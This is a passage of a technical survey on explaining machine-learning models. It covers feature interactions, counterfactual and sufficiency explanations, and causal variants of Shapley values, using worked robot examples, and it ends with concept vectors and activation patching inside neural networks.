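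The split depends on the background distribution, though. If a person is near 90% of the time instead of half the time, the average braking of robot A becomes 0.45, the wet floor's main effect 0.45, the person's main effect 0.05 and the interaction 0.05. The interaction shrinks from a quarter of the output to a twentieth, even though robot A still brakes only when both conditions hold. A small interaction term can therefore mean that the features hardly interact, or that the analyst chose a background in which one of them hardly varies. A full split also has one term for every subset of features, so most methods stop at pairs, and 20 features already have 190 pairs.

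### Scores for pairs of features

Some recent methods look for interactions by extending contribution scores. A contribution score is itself a function of the input, so an analyst can apply the attribution method to it again. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) does this with Integrated Gradients. The second pass splits each feature's score into a row of scores, one for each feature it might interact with, which add up to the original score. If the model is additive, all the scores for pairs of different features are zero.

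For robot B, measured against a dry floor with nobody near, the method gives 3/4 to the floor, 3/4 to the person and nothing to the pair. If robot A multiplies its inputs, the entries for floor with floor, floor with person, person with floor, and person with person are each 1/4. The non-zero pair scores correctly indicate an interaction. But the 1/4 for "floor with floor" isn't an effect of the floor alone, because a wet floor with nobody near has no effect in robot A. Half of the interaction therefore appears in entries that look like main effects.

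Butler and colleagues tested the method on a flexible regression model fitted to 500 noisy samples from a known formula, $3x_1x_2x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_5x_6 + x_6x_7x_8$. The second-order and third-order scores recovered the combinations in the formula. Butler and colleagues also explained the predicted prices of three randomly chosen houses in Taipei. The single-feature scores differed from house to house, but in all three the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude appeared to affect the predicted price jointly. Three houses are too few to establish much, and they call the results preliminary.

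The method in *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) replaces features with random values from the data. A feature's main effect is the drop in output when only that feature is replaced. The interaction of two features is the drop when both are replaced, minus their main effects. Oh presents the main effect as strictly free of interaction.

The printed formulas don't achieve that. In robot A, replacing either feature lowers the braking from 1 to an average of 1/2, and replacing both lowers it to 1/4. The main effects are therefore 1/2 each, and the interaction is 3/4 − 1 = −1/4. Each main effect contains the whole interaction, so subtracting both removes the interaction twice and reverses its sign. Oh interprets a negative value as one feature restraining the other, but in robot A each feature needs the other.

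The reported test results are hard to reconcile with the formulas. Oh reports main effects below 0.01 for a rule like the one for the stairway light, where the formula gives 1/2 or −1/2 at every input. The reported figure may be an average in which these values cancel, or the software may calculate something else. On a model with two additive features and two that multiply, the interaction score was 1,952.7 times larger for the multiplying pair than for the additive features. With an extension of SHAP to pairs, it was 41.9 times larger. But the score for the additive features was 0.0006, and dividing by a number so close to zero produces a huge ratio even if the multiplying pair's score is wrong. Oh also found that smoking raised predicted insurance charges almost entirely in combination with age and body mass index. That could well be true, but an insurer would need to check the split between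 smoking's separate and combined effects with another method before relying on it.

### Models with readable curves

An additive model has no interactions to estimate, because it is a sum of separate functions, $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. Robot B is an example. Its designer can plot each function as a curve, and together the curves make up the whole model. Changing a feature's value changes the output by the difference in height between the two points on its curve, whatever the other features are. Partial dependence, ICE and ALE all give this same curve, apart from a vertical shift, even if the features are correlated.

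However, an additive model can't represent a rule like robot A's. The closest additive approximation outputs 3/4 when both conditions hold, 1/4 when one holds and −1/4 when neither does, so it is wrong by 1/4 in all four situations. Adding a term for the pair removes the error, and a two-way table is still easy to read. *VINE* notes that newer interpretable models may be about as accurate as black boxes on some problems. Where they are, reading the model directly is safer than explaining a more complicated one afterwards.

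Readable curves can still mislead about individual features. If the laser and camera always agree, a designer could raise the laser's curve and lower the camera's by the same amount at every distance without changing the robot's speed. Both versions are readable, but they differ in how much the laser appears to matter.

### Counterfactual cases

People who receive a decision often want a shorter explanation than a curve. In 2018, Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed a standard form: the output was $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had taken other values, with everything else the same, the output would have been $p'$. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told that they would have received the loan if their income had been 35,000 instead of 30,000.

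To find such a case, software looks for an input $c$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}\bigl(f(c),\, y\bigr) + \lambda\,\text{dist}(c, x)$$

The first term is small if the model's output for $c$ is close to the desired output $y$. The second is small if $c$ is close to the actual input $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Many different choices of $c$ may do almost equally well, so a later method, DiCE, searches for several at once and rewards variety among them.

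Counterfactuals can show that a feature matters even when its attribution score is relatively low. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of a model that outputs yes if $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5. With both inputs at 1, the total is 0.55. LIME and SHAP give $x_1$ the higher score because its coefficient is larger. But lowering $x_2$ to 0.49 changes the output to no, as does lowering $x_1$ to 0.88. This information would be useful to an applicant who can't change $x_1$.

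### Sets of features that guarantee the output

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output, whereas a counterfactual describes a change that would alter it. Huang and Marques-Silva used these minimal sets to decide which features were relevant. Each set can be read as a rule, such as "if the floor is wet and a person is near, the robot brakes fully, whatever else is true."

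That rule holds for both robots, but they differ at other inputs. When the floor is dry and nobody is near, either condition alone guarantees robot A's output of 0. Robot B's output of −1/2 depends on both conditions, so neither alone guarantees it.

A strict guarantee is often impractical for a large model, because some unusual combination of the remaining features will usually change the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues, who had introduced LIME, relaxed the requirement in a method called Anchors. It looks for conditions under which the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, and prefers those that apply to many cases.

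### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

In 2021 Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, brought scores, rules and counterfactuals into one framework with two probabilities. For a condition $c$ and an output $y$,

$$PS = P(\text{output is } y \mid c \text{ holds}) \qquad\qquad PN = P(c \text{ holds} \mid \text{output is } y)$$

$PS$ is the probability of sufficiency and $PN$ the probability of necessity. Both depend on the distribution of inputs, which the analyst has to choose, and on a yes-or-no definition of the output. If $y$ is "the robot brakes at all" and the four combinations are equally likely, the values are:

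| Condition | Robot A: PS | Robot A: PN | Robot B: PS | Robot B: PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor is wet | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Person is near | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

A wet floor is necessary but not sufficient for robot A to brake, and sufficient but not necessary for robot B. A person would describe the two robots in much the same way. However, the result depends on the choice of output. If $y$ were "the robot brakes fully", all the figures would be the same for both robots.

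Watson and colleagues also show that, for a yes-or-no output, the expected output $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula is the probability that the features in $S$ are sufficient. A feature's Shapley value is thus the amount it adds to the sufficiency of other sets, averaged over all of them. They instead report the sets that reach a chosen level of sufficiency, leaving out any set that the user would consider worse than another on the list.

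On credit and spam data, the LENS algorithm found sets of features that were more sufficient than SHAP's top-ranked features at every set size from one to nine. LENS searches for sufficiency and SHAP doesn't, so this mainly shows that a high SHAP score doesn't imply sufficiency. The comparison with Anchors is more informative because Anchors also searches for sufficiency. With a required probability of 90%, Anchors fell short on 14 of 100 credit applications and LENS on none.

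LENS does this by checking every subset of features, which is impossible for raw images or long texts. For the spam filter, Watson and colleagues divided each email into ten parts, such as the sender's address and the subject line. They found that replacing the sender's address and either the recipient's address or the first sentence was enough to get some spam through. They argue, reasonably, that people couldn't follow an explanation with dozens of parts anyway, but grouping features this way means somebody has to choose the parts before the search begins.

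"Necessary" has another meaning in this literature. Mothilal and colleagues call a feature's value a but-for cause if changing it alone changes the output. When the floor is wet and a person is near, robot B would still brake at 1/4 if the floor were dry, so the wet floor is not a but-for cause of the fact that it brakes, even though $PN$ is 2/3. The but-for test applies to this one occasion, while $PN$ reflects how many of the robot's braking episodes involve a wet floor.

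Mothilal and colleagues used counterfactual searches to check whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. For 200 people in each of three datasets, they first let the search change only one top-ranked feature. The necessity score is the share of requested counterfactuals that this search found. They then fixed that feature and let all the others vary. The sufficiency score measures how much harder the search became.

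On German credit records, changing a top-three feature produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time, but the dataset has 20 features, so this compares changing one feature with changing 17. The low sufficiency is harder to explain this way. Fixing a top-ranked feature hardly hindered the search for counterfactuals on the German records or on income data, so the feature's current value did very little to guarantee the output. On loan data, the lender's own grade dominated the rankings, and changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. Even there, sufficiency stayed below 20% when the search used DiCE.

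Three methods gave very different explanations of a hospital model that uses over 200 features to predict whether a patient will be admitted. DiCE highlighted the triage measurements, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP demographic features, though all three could be right about the model.

Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of check in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, using records of oil and gas prospects with 35 attributes and four types of classifier. They expected the highest-ranked feature to be both the most necessary and the most sufficient, but in some cases the order didn't match. The example of Robot B suggests that this expectation was too strict. A wet floor is fully sufficient but only partly necessary for the robot to brake, and a single ranking can't express both facts.

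### When a counterfactual explains

Woodward's standard gives a reason not to offer counterfactuals alone as explanations. "Had the ball been slower, the window would have survived" seems to explain the broken window, but only because the listener supplies a generalisation about glass and speed. The counterfactual about a heavier Earth suggests no such generalisation. On this view, a counterfactual explains only to the extent that it suggests a correct generalisation.

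An image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The statement "Had the shovel been red, the label would have been right" is true, but it is puzzling because it doesn't explain why the colour matters. The rule "The classifier tends to label mostly yellow pictures as bananas" would explain this, if further pictures confirmed it.

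A counterfactual can also suggest a wrong generalisation, because it gives the model's output for only two inputs and many rules fit both. In the loan example, suppose the model approves incomes between 35,000 and 60,000 and rejects all others. The applicant who earns 30,000 is correctly told that 35,000 would have been enough, and she naturally infers that more income is always better. But the model would also reject her at 70,000.

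Woodward's minimal condition weakens this argument. It requires a generalisation that gets the actual case and at least one different case right, and a two-row table in which 30,000 is rejected and 35,000 is approved meets this condition. Anyone who accepts a complete table of inputs and outputs as a minimal explanation has no clear reason to refuse the two-row one. A bare counterfactual and a rule then seem to differ in degree, by how many other cases each gets right. The weaker claim that a bare counterfactual is about the shallowest explanation available still stands. Experiments with users partly support it, and an applicant who only wants to know what would get her the loan may not need anything deeper.

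Sufficient sets also fall short by the same standard. "If the floor is wet and a person is near, the robot brakes fully" covers many cases, but it gives no input at which the robot would do anything else. A rule and a counterfactual together can still leave some inputs uncovered. For example, LORE, a method by Guidotti and colleagues, might report that the model refuses a clerk under 26 who has no car and an income of 800, and that it would approve an income above 900. Neither statement covers an income of 850, but a response curve for income would, which is a good reason to show the curve as well.

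### The same rule and a broken wire

Someone who knows that the stairway light is on when exactly one switch is up knows its whole input-output rule. They can predict whether the light is on for every position of the switches and explain any change by pointing to a switch that was flipped.

An electrician could build that light in two ways. In ordinary wiring, two wires run between the switches, and current reaches the lamp through one or the other, depending on the switch positions. Alternatively, each switch could send a signal along its own wire to a chip that controls the lamp. If one of the two wires between the switches breaks, the light comes on for only one of the two combinations of switch positions that should turn it on. If the wire from the lower switch to the chip breaks and the chip treats a lost signal as "down", the upper switch alone controls the light. The rule correctly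 describes both installations when they are intact, but it is not enough to predict the effect of either fault.

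## Effects that reach the output through other features

A response curve or a counterfactual changes one feature and holds the others fixed. This is easy in software but often impossible with a physical robot. If someone spills water in front of a delivery robot, the wetness reading changes, and then the wheels slip, which changes a second reading.

Let $W$ be the wetness of the floor and $S$ the wheel slip, both measured relative to their usual values, so that each averages zero. (The figures are invented.) Water causes slip, and the robot's model turns slip into a braking command:

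$$S = 3W + N \qquad\qquad \text{braking} = 2S$$

$N$ is noise from everything else that makes the wheels slip, such as worn tyres, and also averages zero. The model receives both readings but does not use $W$. When $W = 1$ and $N = 0.5$, the slip is 3.5 and the robot brakes 7 more than usual.

Standard SHAP, which uses the interventional version of Shapley values, gives slip the whole 7 and wetness zero. This is correct about the model, since changing only the wetness reading doesn't change the braking. But raising the actual wetness from 0 to 1 raises slip by 3, which raises braking by 6. This effect of wetness is called indirect because it passes through another variable, slip. A technician who saw the zero might wrongly conclude that mopping the floor wouldn't reduce braking.

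In *Causal Explanations for Performance in Radio Networks*, Kelen, Kersch and Benczúr note that an antenna's tilt in a mobile phone network affects performance through coverage, interference and load, so an explanation will mostly list those factors and leave out the tilt. They also built an artificial case with three independent inputs, a fourth input equal to their sum, and a target equal to twice that sum plus noise. In an ordinary model, the three inputs had average scores of about 0.003 each, and their sum had 0.79. When the model had to learn from the three inputs before it could use the sum, the three inputs had scores of about 0.5 each, and the sum had almost zero.

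### Why correlation is not enough

Conditional Shapley values seem to solve the problem. If wetness comes first, learning that $W = 1$ raises the expected braking by 6, and slip then adds 1. If slip comes first, it adds 7 and wetness adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are 3 for wetness and 4 for slip.

But these scores depend only on correlation. Suppose instead that slipping wheels throw spray onto the wetness sensor, and the correlation in the robot's log is the same. Wetness would still score 3, even though wetting the sensor would not make the wheels slip.

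*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) compares four causal structures that produce the same correlation between two features. The first feature may cause the second, as the season affects the temperature, or the second may cause the first. A third factor may cause both, as a genetic predisposition might cause obesity and sleep apnoea, or each feature may affect the other. Ordinary conditional scores are identical in all four cases. To tell them apart, a method needs at least part of a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

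### Asymmetric Shapley values

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages only over orderings in which known causes come before their effects. In the wet-floor example, this leaves one ordering, so wetness gets 6 and slip gets 1, the part of the braking that wetness did not predict.

The user supplies whatever causal order they know, even if it is only that one feature precedes the others. To use this order, the method drops the symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every combination. Frye and colleagues argue that equal scores are undesirable when one of the features causes the other.

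One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a neural network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The test placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Its contribution came largely through features such as marital status, occupation and working hours, which would matter to an auditor looking for discrimination.

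The analyst can also reverse the order and put effects before causes, which favours immediate causes. For the wet floor, this again gives 0 and 7. Neither order is wrong, but readers need to know which one the analyst used.

The scores can also change even if the model and data stay the same. Heskes and colleagues show this with the same rule as the stairway light. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, each gets a score of 1/4 when the light is on. If a user declares that the first switch precedes the second, even with a causal effect of zero, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first switch and 1/2 for the second.

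### Causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values keep every ordering but change what it means for a feature to be known. For a set of features $T$, the expected output becomes

$$v(T) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)\bigr]$$

Here the intervention takes place in the world, so it also affects features that depend on those in $T$. Confusingly, the intervention in "interventional" Shapley values applies only to the model's inputs. If the wetness comes from spray, setting $W = 1$ does not change slip, and wetness correctly scores zero.

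Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's contribution in two. Suppose the features in $T$ are already set, feature $i$ comes next, and $R$ contains the rest:

$$\text{direct} = E[f(x_T, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_T)] - E[f(x_T, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_T)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[f(x_T, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_T, x_i)] - E[f(x_T, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_T)]$$

The direct part is the change in the output when feature $i$ takes its actual value and the remaining features keep their old distribution. The indirect part is the further change when their distribution shifts in response. When wetness comes first, its direct effect is 0 and its indirect effect is 6. When it comes second, slip is already fixed and both effects are 0. Averaging over the two orders gives wetness a score of 3, all indirect. Slip scores 4, all direct.

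The value of 3 is awkward because making the floor this wet would not raise braking by 3. It omits half the effect because half the orderings fix the slip before wetness can change it. Heskes and colleagues defend the averaging with a theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios. They acknowledge that the asymmetric approach may be better when events have a clear order in time, since, according to other theories, people mostly blame the root cause.

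The user supplies a partial causal order and specifies why features at the same level vary together. Setting one of these features changes the others if they affect each other, but not if they share a hidden cause. The software package *shapr* (2025) offers both asymmetric and causal Shapley values and takes this information as input. The package must also estimate the distribution of the features, which Heskes and colleagues did by assuming it was multivariate normal.

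Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Standard scores explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric scores assigned most of the weight to the season, and causal scores assigned weight to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, but they did not ask any users and say that user studies are still needed.

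### Scores for arrows

If wetness and slip each get a single score, the 7 must be divided between them, even though the same effect passes through both. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by scoring the arrows of the graph. Compared with a case where everything has its usual value, the arrow from wetness to slip gets 6, the arrow from the noise to slip gets 1, and the arrow from slip to braking gets their sum, 7.

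To calculate the scores, the software starts with every feature at its background value and follows the arrows from the root causes to the output, one path at a time. Whenever it reaches the output, it credits the resulting change to every arrow on that path. It averages these credits over the orders in which it could have followed the arrows. The user has to supply the whole graph, a function that determines each feature from its causes, and a background case.

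The result also helps a user think about what would happen if one causal link broke. If the technician fitted tyres that grip equally well on wet and dry floors, the first arrow would disappear and the robot would brake by 1 instead of 7.

Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, where they could calculate the correct direct and indirect effects. One dataset was artificial, and the other came from a health survey of 9,932 people. Shapley Flow made no errors. Standard SHAP got the direct effects right but missed indirect ones, and asymmetric Shapley values made errors on both. These results show that the algorithm correctly calculates the effects its graph implies, but not that the graph is right. Wang and colleagues call their own graph for the health survey an oversimplification for illustration only.

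The survey also shows how conditional scores can mislead. The model predicted the risk of death for a 40-year-old, compared with a 35-year-old. The conditional method gave age a score of −0.26, as though being older lowered the risk. The person had low blood magnesium, which is more common at higher ages. When the method added magnesium before age, the low magnesium implied someone older than 40, so adding the true age lowered the predicted risk. Standard SHAP gave age a score of +0.10, and the asymmetric method gave it +0.16.

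### Counterfactual Shapley values

Causal Shapley values average over whatever the features don't record, even when the case being explained reveals some of it. Suppose half of a fleet's robots have studded tyres that never slip, and the log doesn't record which ones. Floors are now either wet ($W = 1$) or dry ($W = 0$), equally often. A robot with ordinary tyres has a slip of 3 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one, and braking is still $2S$. One robot crosses a wet floor without slipping, so it must have studded tyres, and the water had no effect on its braking. Yet the causal Shapley value of the wet floor is 0.75, because wet floors increase braking on average across the fleet.

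Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, use what happened to infer the unseen conditions, as in the abduction stage of a counterfactual. Their basic quantity is the natural total effect of a set of variables $Z$ on an outcome $Y$:

$$NTE(Z, Y \mid u' \to u) = Y_{Z(u)}(u) - Y_{Z(u')}(u)$$

Here $u$ stands for the unseen conditions on the actual occasion and $u'$ for those on another occasion drawn at random. The first term is the outcome that occurred. The second is the outcome if the variables in $Z$ had taken their values from the other occasion and everything else about the actual occasion had stayed the same. The counterfactual Shapley value of a feature is the amount it adds to the natural total effect, averaged over all orderings and over the unseen conditions that fit the observations.

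For the robot with studded tyres, replacing the wet floor with a dry one changes nothing, so the wet floor scores zero. In the original example, the method gives 3 and 4, as causal Shapley values do, because wetness has the same effect every time.

| Method | What the user adds to the model and data | Wetness | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SHAP | Nothing | 0 | 7 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | A causal order, which may be partial | 6 | 1 |
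| Causal Shapley values | The order, and why features at the same level move together | 3 (indirect) | 4 (direct) |
| Shapley Flow | The whole graph and a function for each feature | 6 (arrow to slip) | 7 (arrow to braking) |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | A structural causal model, or experiments that narrow it down | 3 | 4 |

Lee and colleagues tested their counterfactual method on pictures of coloured digits in which colour was correlated with the digit, except that zeros were white. One classifier learned from the colours and another received only grey pictures. Conditional scores did not distinguish the two classifiers. Causal scores did, but they attributed the first classifier's recognition of a zero partly to colour, although changing the hue of a white digit has no effect. For the same case, the counterfactual method gave a range of scores for colour that included 0.

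Lee and colleagues present this as the more intuitive result, but the intuition is that of two fictional engineers, Alice and Bob, and was not tested with users. The method also requires more than the others. Lee and colleagues state that data almost never determine a structural causal model, which is why their scores for the digits were ranges rather than single numbers.

### A robot arm and a lever

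Robots seem well suited to these methods because engineers already know much of the physics. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared standard and causal scores on a real robot arm that had to move a lever to a given angle. Software picked the start and target angles at random between −1 and 1 radian, keeping them more than 0.4 radians apart.

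A neural network controlled the arm. It learned by trial and error, with a penalty of 1 at every step until the lever was within 0.025 radians of the target, first in two simulators of increasing realism and then without further training on the real arm. The network received eight input features:

- the angles of three joints
- the opening of the gripper
- the horizontal and vertical distances from the end of the arm to the lever
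- the lever's present angle and its target angle.

It returned four commands, one to move each joint and one to open or close the gripper.

Remman and colleagues supplied a causal order with the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and distances, and finally the lever angle. They assumed that features at the same level affect each other and share no hidden cause. They acknowledge that the target angle affects none of the other features, and that they put it first only because the software requires a place for every feature. They also acknowledge that the order treats the joints as affecting the gripper, which they may not.

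They ran 15 episodes on the real arm, explained the network's commands at three moments from two of them, and used the other 13 as the background. KernelSHAP is SHAP's main general-purpose algorithm, and causal SHAP is their version of causal Shapley values.

| Moment | KernelSHAP | Causal SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the lever with the gripper closed | More weight on the distances | More weight on the joint angles, slightly less on the lever angle |
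| Grasping the lever | Lever angle matters most | Lever angle matters least overall |
| Pulling the lever | Distances make up over half the total for three of the four commands | More weight on the joint angles |

Both methods gave the target angle similar scores at all three moments, which suggests that causal SHAP found no indirect effect for it despite its place in the order.

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can produce explanations that agree better with human intuition, but the evidence for this is very weak. They did not show the explanations to anybody, so the intuition is their own. They reason that the commands move the joints and that it is difficult to control something without knowing where it is, but the network might get that information from the distances. The causal order also favours the joint angles from the start, because the method passes credit from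 later features to earlier ones. The result for grasping goes against intuition, because grasping a lever requires knowing where it is. Remman and colleagues call this result curious and suspect that the lever angle lost credit to features earlier in the order.

The experiment does show that the choice of method can reverse a conclusion about a real robot. One method ranked the lever-angle sensor as most important during the grasp, while the other ranked it as least important.

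### True to the model or true to the data

Some researchers think an explanation of a model should ignore causal relations in the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a feature of the real object from the number entered into the algorithm. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. One finds an input's effect by changing its number and keeping the others fixed, as standard SHAP does.

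Janzing and colleagues therefore consider it an error for the conditional method to credit an unused copy of a feature, as it did when robot A's records had a second column for "person near". They warn against "improving" SHAP by filling in missing values more realistically.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Scores for a rejected loan applicant should be true to the model, because the applicant wants to know about the bank's model. A biologist uses the model only as a tool for learning about genes, so the scores should be true to the data.

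They tested both cases. For the loans, they fitted a model of default risk, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell far more when they used the standard ranking than when they used the conditional one. For the genes, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They found more of those 40 genes with the conditional ranking than with the standard one.

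The loan test favours the standard method by design. In a linear model, a feature's standard score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason for the result, but it also means the test could hardly have come out differently. Real applicants also cannot change one number at a time. An applicant who works longer hours to raise her income may have to give up a course, and the model may also use education. She needs to know how the model treats its inputs and how her actions would change them.

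In the gene test, conditional scores spread credit among correlated genes, which helps a biologist who wants a list of candidates for the laboratory. But a gene can receive credit without affecting the drug response, so scores that are "true to the data" reflect correlations in the data rather than causes of the response.

Wang and colleagues resolve the dispute most convincingly, by pointing out that each side is explaining a different system. If the system is the braking software alone, wetness contributes 0. If it also includes the floor and the wheels, wetness contributes 6. Both numbers are correct, and an explanation only needs to state which system it covers.

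### If the true causal model were known

Karimi goes further than any of these researchers, claiming that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for complete explanations. The sufficiency theorem assumes that the causal graph has no loops, that no unmeasured variable affects two measured ones, and that the variables from outside the model are well defined. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true model, so the theorem follows almost directly from that definition.

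The necessity theorem assumes that any two different models disagree on some question, but this is not always true. For example, replacing $S = 3W + N$ with $S = 3W + 2M$, where $M$ is always half of $N$, changes the equation and the outside variable but not the answer to any observational, interventional or counterfactual question about wetness, slip or braking. The theorem is also about answering all the questions together, so a technician who only asks whether mopping would reduce the braking needs to know that one effect, not every equation.

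Karimi defends this ideal by comparing it to the best possible classifier, which nobody has but which sets the target for real classifiers. This is a reasonable way to define the goal, but it does not help users find the graph. Frye and colleagues note that datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features and that a full causal model of them is exceedingly rare. Even with two features, data alone may not show which causes the other. If wetness and noise are normally distributed, a log of wetness and slip fits "slip causes wetness" and "wetness causes slip" equally well. An engineer could find the direction by pouring water on the floor, but a bank cannot run a similar experiment by changing people's age or sex.

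Standard SHAP amounts to using a causal graph with no arrows between the features, so leaving the graph out still makes a causal assumption. Karimi therefore recommends partial causal models and argues that they hold up better when the environment changes, because such a change typically alters only one mechanism. If the robot moves to a building with rubber floors, wetness may cause less slip, but slip still causes the same braking.

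In all of these graphs, the trained model is a single node that the features' arrows point to. The graph inside a neural network differs because its developers can read every connection from the file that stores the network. Karimi describes research on those connections as exact causal discovery, but says that a graph with billions of parts is far too large for a person to follow.

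## Tracing a feature's effect inside a neural network

To make the graph inside a neural network readable, researchers look for a few intermediate quantities that carry most of an input feature's effect on the output. In the toy robot, the proximity alarm was such a quantity, linking distance to speed.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into a new list of numbers for the next layer, and each place in the list is a neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains why a neuron usually doesn't stand for just one thing, such as stripes or the state of Texas. Networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many methods therefore look for meaningful combinations of neurons.

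### Concepts as intermediate steps

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which test whether a concept chosen by a person affects a network's output. Suppose an engineer suspects that a delivery robot's camera network recognises people by their high-visibility jackets. The test has five steps:

1. Collect pictures that show such jackets and random pictures that don't.
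2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the jackets.
4. For each picture of a person, calculate how fast the "person" output changes as the activations move along $v$.
5. Report the share of these pictures for which the output rises.

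The calculation in step 4 is a directional derivative:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\bigl(a(x)\bigr) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for picture $x$, and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the "person" output. Say the layer has only two neurons and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the output rises by 2 per unit of the first neuron and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second, the derivative is $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$. If the derivative is positive for 90 of 100 pictures of people, the concept's score is 0.9.

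A score of 0.9 would worry the engineer, since most pedestrians don't wear such jackets. But the score depends only on the sign of the derivative, so a tiny effect in 90 pictures scores as high as a large one. A direction fitted to two sets of random pictures can also get a high score by chance, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and compared the results.

Unlike a linear probe, a classifier that only detects whether a layer contains certain information, this method uses a derivative. Sawant and Krejčí point out that finding information in a layer doesn't show how the network uses it. The derivative along a concept activation vector does show that the output would respond to a change in that direction. But it doesn't show what in a particular picture produced the activations, and the engineer has to think of a concept, such as jackets, before testing for it.

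Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the network's own units instead. It builds on an older method that divides the output among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then divides those shares among the neurons of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. The shares add up to the same total at every layer. The pixels' shares form a heat map of where in the picture the evidence came from.

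Achtibat and colleagues added a filter that produces a separate heat map for a single unit. At a chosen layer, the software keeps that unit's share, sets the others to zero and continues down to the pixels. To find out what the unit responds to, a person looks at the training pictures in which its share was largest.

Suppose the camera network gives "person" an output of 10 (the figures are invented). At a late layer, the method assigns 6 of this to a unit whose training pictures all show legs, 3 to a unit whose pictures show bright jackets, and 1 to everything else. The ordinary heat map covers the pedestrian and a traffic cone beside her, while the map for the jacket unit covers only the cone. The engineer now knows that the network treated the cone as a jacket and the jacket as evidence of a person, which the ordinary map could not have shown. However, the method only divides credit for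 one output, without changing anything in the network to test whether the output changes accordingly.

### Activation patching

Activation patching makes such a change. It copies an activation from one run of a network into another and measures how much of the output comes with it. Researchers use it mostly on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by giving every possible token a score called a logit. A language model has a separate list of activations for each token of the prompt at each layer, so a researcher can test one place at a time:

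1. Clean run: give the model "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and store all the activations.
2. Corrupted run: give it the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".
3. Patched run: repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run and let the model compute everything after it.
4. Compare the three outputs:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

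A suitable output is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Four patches might then give these results (again invented):

| Place of the patch | Austin minus Sacramento | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| City's name, layer 5 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| City's name, layer 20 | −2.3 | 0.1 |
| Last word, layer 5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Last word, layer 20 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

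At layer 5, nearly all the information that distinguishes the two prompts is still at the city's name. By layer 20, it has moved to the last word, where the model predicts what comes next. The numerator is an indirect effect of the city's name, because the prompt still contains "Oakland" and only the patched activation is set to the value it would have had with "Dallas".

The direction of copying can change the result. Suppose two parts of the network both carry the city's identity, and either is enough to produce the answer. Copying one of them from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the whole answer, so its share is 1. Copying the same part from the corrupted run into the clean run changes nothing, because the other part still carries the city's identity. The first experiment tests whether the part is sufficient and the second tests whether it is necessary, so a researcher who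 runs only one can badly misjudge the part.

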